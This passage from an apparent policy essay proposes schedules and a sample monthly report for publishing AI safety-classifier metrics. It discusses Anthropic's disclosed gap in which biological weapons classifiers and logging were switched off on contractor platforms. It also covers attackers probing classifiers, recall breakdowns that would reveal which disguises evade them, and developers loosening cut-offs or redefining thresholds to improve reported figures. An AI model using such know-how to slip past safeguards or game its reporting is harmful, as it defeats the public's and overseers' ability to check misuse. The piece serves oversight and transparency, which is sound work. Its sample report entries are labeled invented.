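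A live public dashboard would shorten the wait to hours. A customer whose fallbacks suddenly doubled could check whether other customers had the same problem. But hourly rates would swing with the time of day and the mix of users, and the developer would sometimes have to correct them. Daily rates published a few days later would avoid most of these swings and corrections and still show a change within the week.

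### A failure that frequent counts would miss

A failure disclosed in Anthropic's August risk report shows the limits of frequent reporting. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on the human feedback platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

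Even hourly counts wouldn't have revealed this, because the logs had no record of the traffic, but a single planted request on those platforms could have. Checks for completeness therefore need their own schedule and must cover channels that customers never use.

Anthropic published its first risk report while the gap was still open and described the gap in the second, about four months after it closed. If a report had been due within 30 days of discovering a failed safeguard, the public could have learned of the gap in the spring.

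To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attack exercises, plus 30 chosen at random from those exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The search was possible only because the transcripts still existed, whereas most transcripts would be gone for an old gap in a customer product.

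Anthropic also corrected its February report, raising its rating of the chemical and biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but someone who read only the February report could easily have missed it.

### A schedule for each kind of figure

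The cost and time needed to produce the figures vary so much that a single schedule would suit few of them. Red-team tests would be poor if they had to be finished every week, and publishing only once a year would hold back counts that the developer already has.

| Figure | When to measure | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and fallbacks, by product surface | Continuously | Monthly, within 10 days |
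| Changes to safeguards | At each change | Same day, or within a week in an emergency |
| Completeness of the logs | Planted requests every week | Monthly |
| Harmless share of blocks | Sample drawn daily | Quarterly, plus an extra sample after a major change |
| Recall on a fixed set of harmful requests | Before each classifier change | With the new figures for that change |
| Resistance to skilled attackers | Twice a year and for each new model | After the developer has fixed serious weaknesses |
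| Audit of the counting method | Yearly | With the auditor's opinion |

Tests on planted requests are quick enough to repeat for every new classifier. With 500 requests, a tester has a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 90%. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% would take about 2,300 requests. Each time, the tester should keep some of the requests for comparison and replace the rest, because the developer may otherwise train against them.

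Separate schedules are worth the extra complication if every figure carries a version number and the recall figure lapses when the classifier changes. Without these rules, readers will put the latest figures side by side even when they describe different versions of the safeguard. Suppose a developer measures 95% recall in March and loosens the classifier in April. In May it could advertise a block rate of 2% next to recall of 95%, although no version of the classifier achieved both.

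### Would frequent figures help attackers?

Attackers can already probe safeguards by seeing what gets blocked, a risk that WinBuzzer (2026) noted in June. Publishing a monthly average adds very little to that risk. An attacker who caused ten extra blocked sessions in the hypothetical month would change the overall rate by 0.001 percentage points.

Very detailed figures are riskier. If a live dashboard showed how many accounts hidden monitoring had flagged on one cloud platform in the past hour, attackers could check whether their own activity had raised the count. The developer could avoid this by publishing monthly, merging small categories and leaving out any count below 100.

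Recall figures need the most care. Attackers would learn which disguise to use from a table showing that the classifier catches 99% of plainly worded requests but only 50% of those with a particular disguise. The developer could publish the overall result and give the breakdown only to its auditor and a public body. Anthropic already treats some information this way. It has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks quickly, let officials test the new safeguards, and give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. One of these reports, from September 2026, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so the public may have waited nine months to read about some cases.

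When a developer files figures confidentially, outsiders can't tell whether the recipient has read them or acted on them. Each filing should therefore have a publication date, such as 90 days after the developer fixes the weakness. Developers don't need to delay announcing that a safeguard has changed. Anthropic announced all four changes to Fable 5's safeguards and evidently didn't think this would help attackers much.

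### Would developers tune their safeguards to the figure?

A developer that has to publish its block rate every month will want it to fall, and the easiest way to lower it is to loosen the cut-off. Publishing less often would only hide the change. It would be better to publish the block rate together with recall on the same version, so that a developer can't improve one by making the other worse without readers noticing.

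Developers could also loosen a classifier just before a measurement, but monthly averages limit the benefit. If the block rate fell from 4% to 2% for the last three days of a 30-day month, the average would still be 3.8%, whereas a figure measured only on the last day would be 2%.

Changing a definition can be an even easier way to improve a result. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models may significantly help such attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, which may be true, but readers can no longer compare the result with earlier ones. When a developer redefines a safeguard metric, it should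 publish results under both definitions for at least two reports.

### Would the figures reveal trade secrets?

The number of sessions on each product surface would tell competitors how fast a business is growing, so developers will probably want to publish percentages alone. But percentages can also reveal more than they seem to. Suppose a developer publishes a block rate of 40% for biology, 2% for everything else and 3.8% overall. Anyone can then calculate biology's share of its sessions:

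(3.8 − 2) / (40 − 2) = 4.7%

If the developer rounded the overall rate to 4%, readers could still estimate the share at about 4% to 7%. If the developer considers that share a secret, it could give the overall rate for that surface only to the auditor.

Anthropic's policy allows redactions in risk reports to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and to comply with the law. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. The same rule would work for safeguard metrics, provided an auditor could see what was redacted.

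### A model report

The table below shows what a monthly report could look like. All the entries are invented. They extend the example of a month with 1,000,000 sessions and assume that the developer replaced version 7 of its classifier with version 8 on day 21.

| Field | Result | Unit | Applies to | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 4.0% (40,000 of 1,000,000) | Session | Whole month | Up to 4.04% if 1% of blocks are missing |
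| Block rate by version | 4.8%, then 2.4% | Session | Version 7, then version 8 | Full count |
| Block rate by surface | Apps 2.5%, coding tool 5.2%, API 8.0% | Session | Whole month | Full count |
| Fallback rate | 3.1% | Session | Whole month | Full count |
| Harmless share of blocks | 75% | Blocked session, 400 labeled | Whole month | 71–79% |
| Harmless blocks outside the safety margin | 15% | Blocked session, 400 labeled | Whole month | 11.5–18.5% |
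| Replay of 10,000 sessions | 480 blocked by version 7, 240 by version 8 | Session | Both versions | Same sessions for both |
| Recall on fixed test | 95% (475 of 500) | Request | Version 7 | 93–97% |
| Recall on fixed test | 94% (470 of 500) | Request | Version 8 | 92–96% |
| Red-team test | No universal jailbreak in 300 hours | Hour of testing | Version 7 only, lapsed on day 21 | Up to one per 100 hours |
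| Exclusions | Staff, the developer's tests, customers with looser safeguards | Session | Whole month | |
| Assurance | Reasonable for counts, limited for labels | | Counting method 3 | Lapses if the method changes |
| Restated figure | Previous month's block rate, from 3.9% to 4.3% | Session | Version 7 | Logs from one cloud platform were missing |

A customer could learn from this that version 8 halved the block rate, and that the change came from the classifier, because the replay used the same sessions for both versions. Version 8 let through five more harmful requests on the fixed test, too few to tell whether it is weaker. Nobody has yet tested how well it resists skilled attackers, and the monthly average of 4.0% would not have shown this.

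A rule for restating figures could require the developer to correct an error within 30 days of finding it, explain the cause and keep the old figure next to the new one. If the correction changes a rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, the developer would also notify customers, and the auditor would state whether its opinion still stands. If a definition changes, the developer would recalculate the previous 12 months of figures, so it would have to keep event records, without any conversation text, for at least that long.

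Labeled figures are harder to restate because most of the conversations will be gone. If the policy on what counts as harmless changes, the developer should mark a break in the series so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the classifier.
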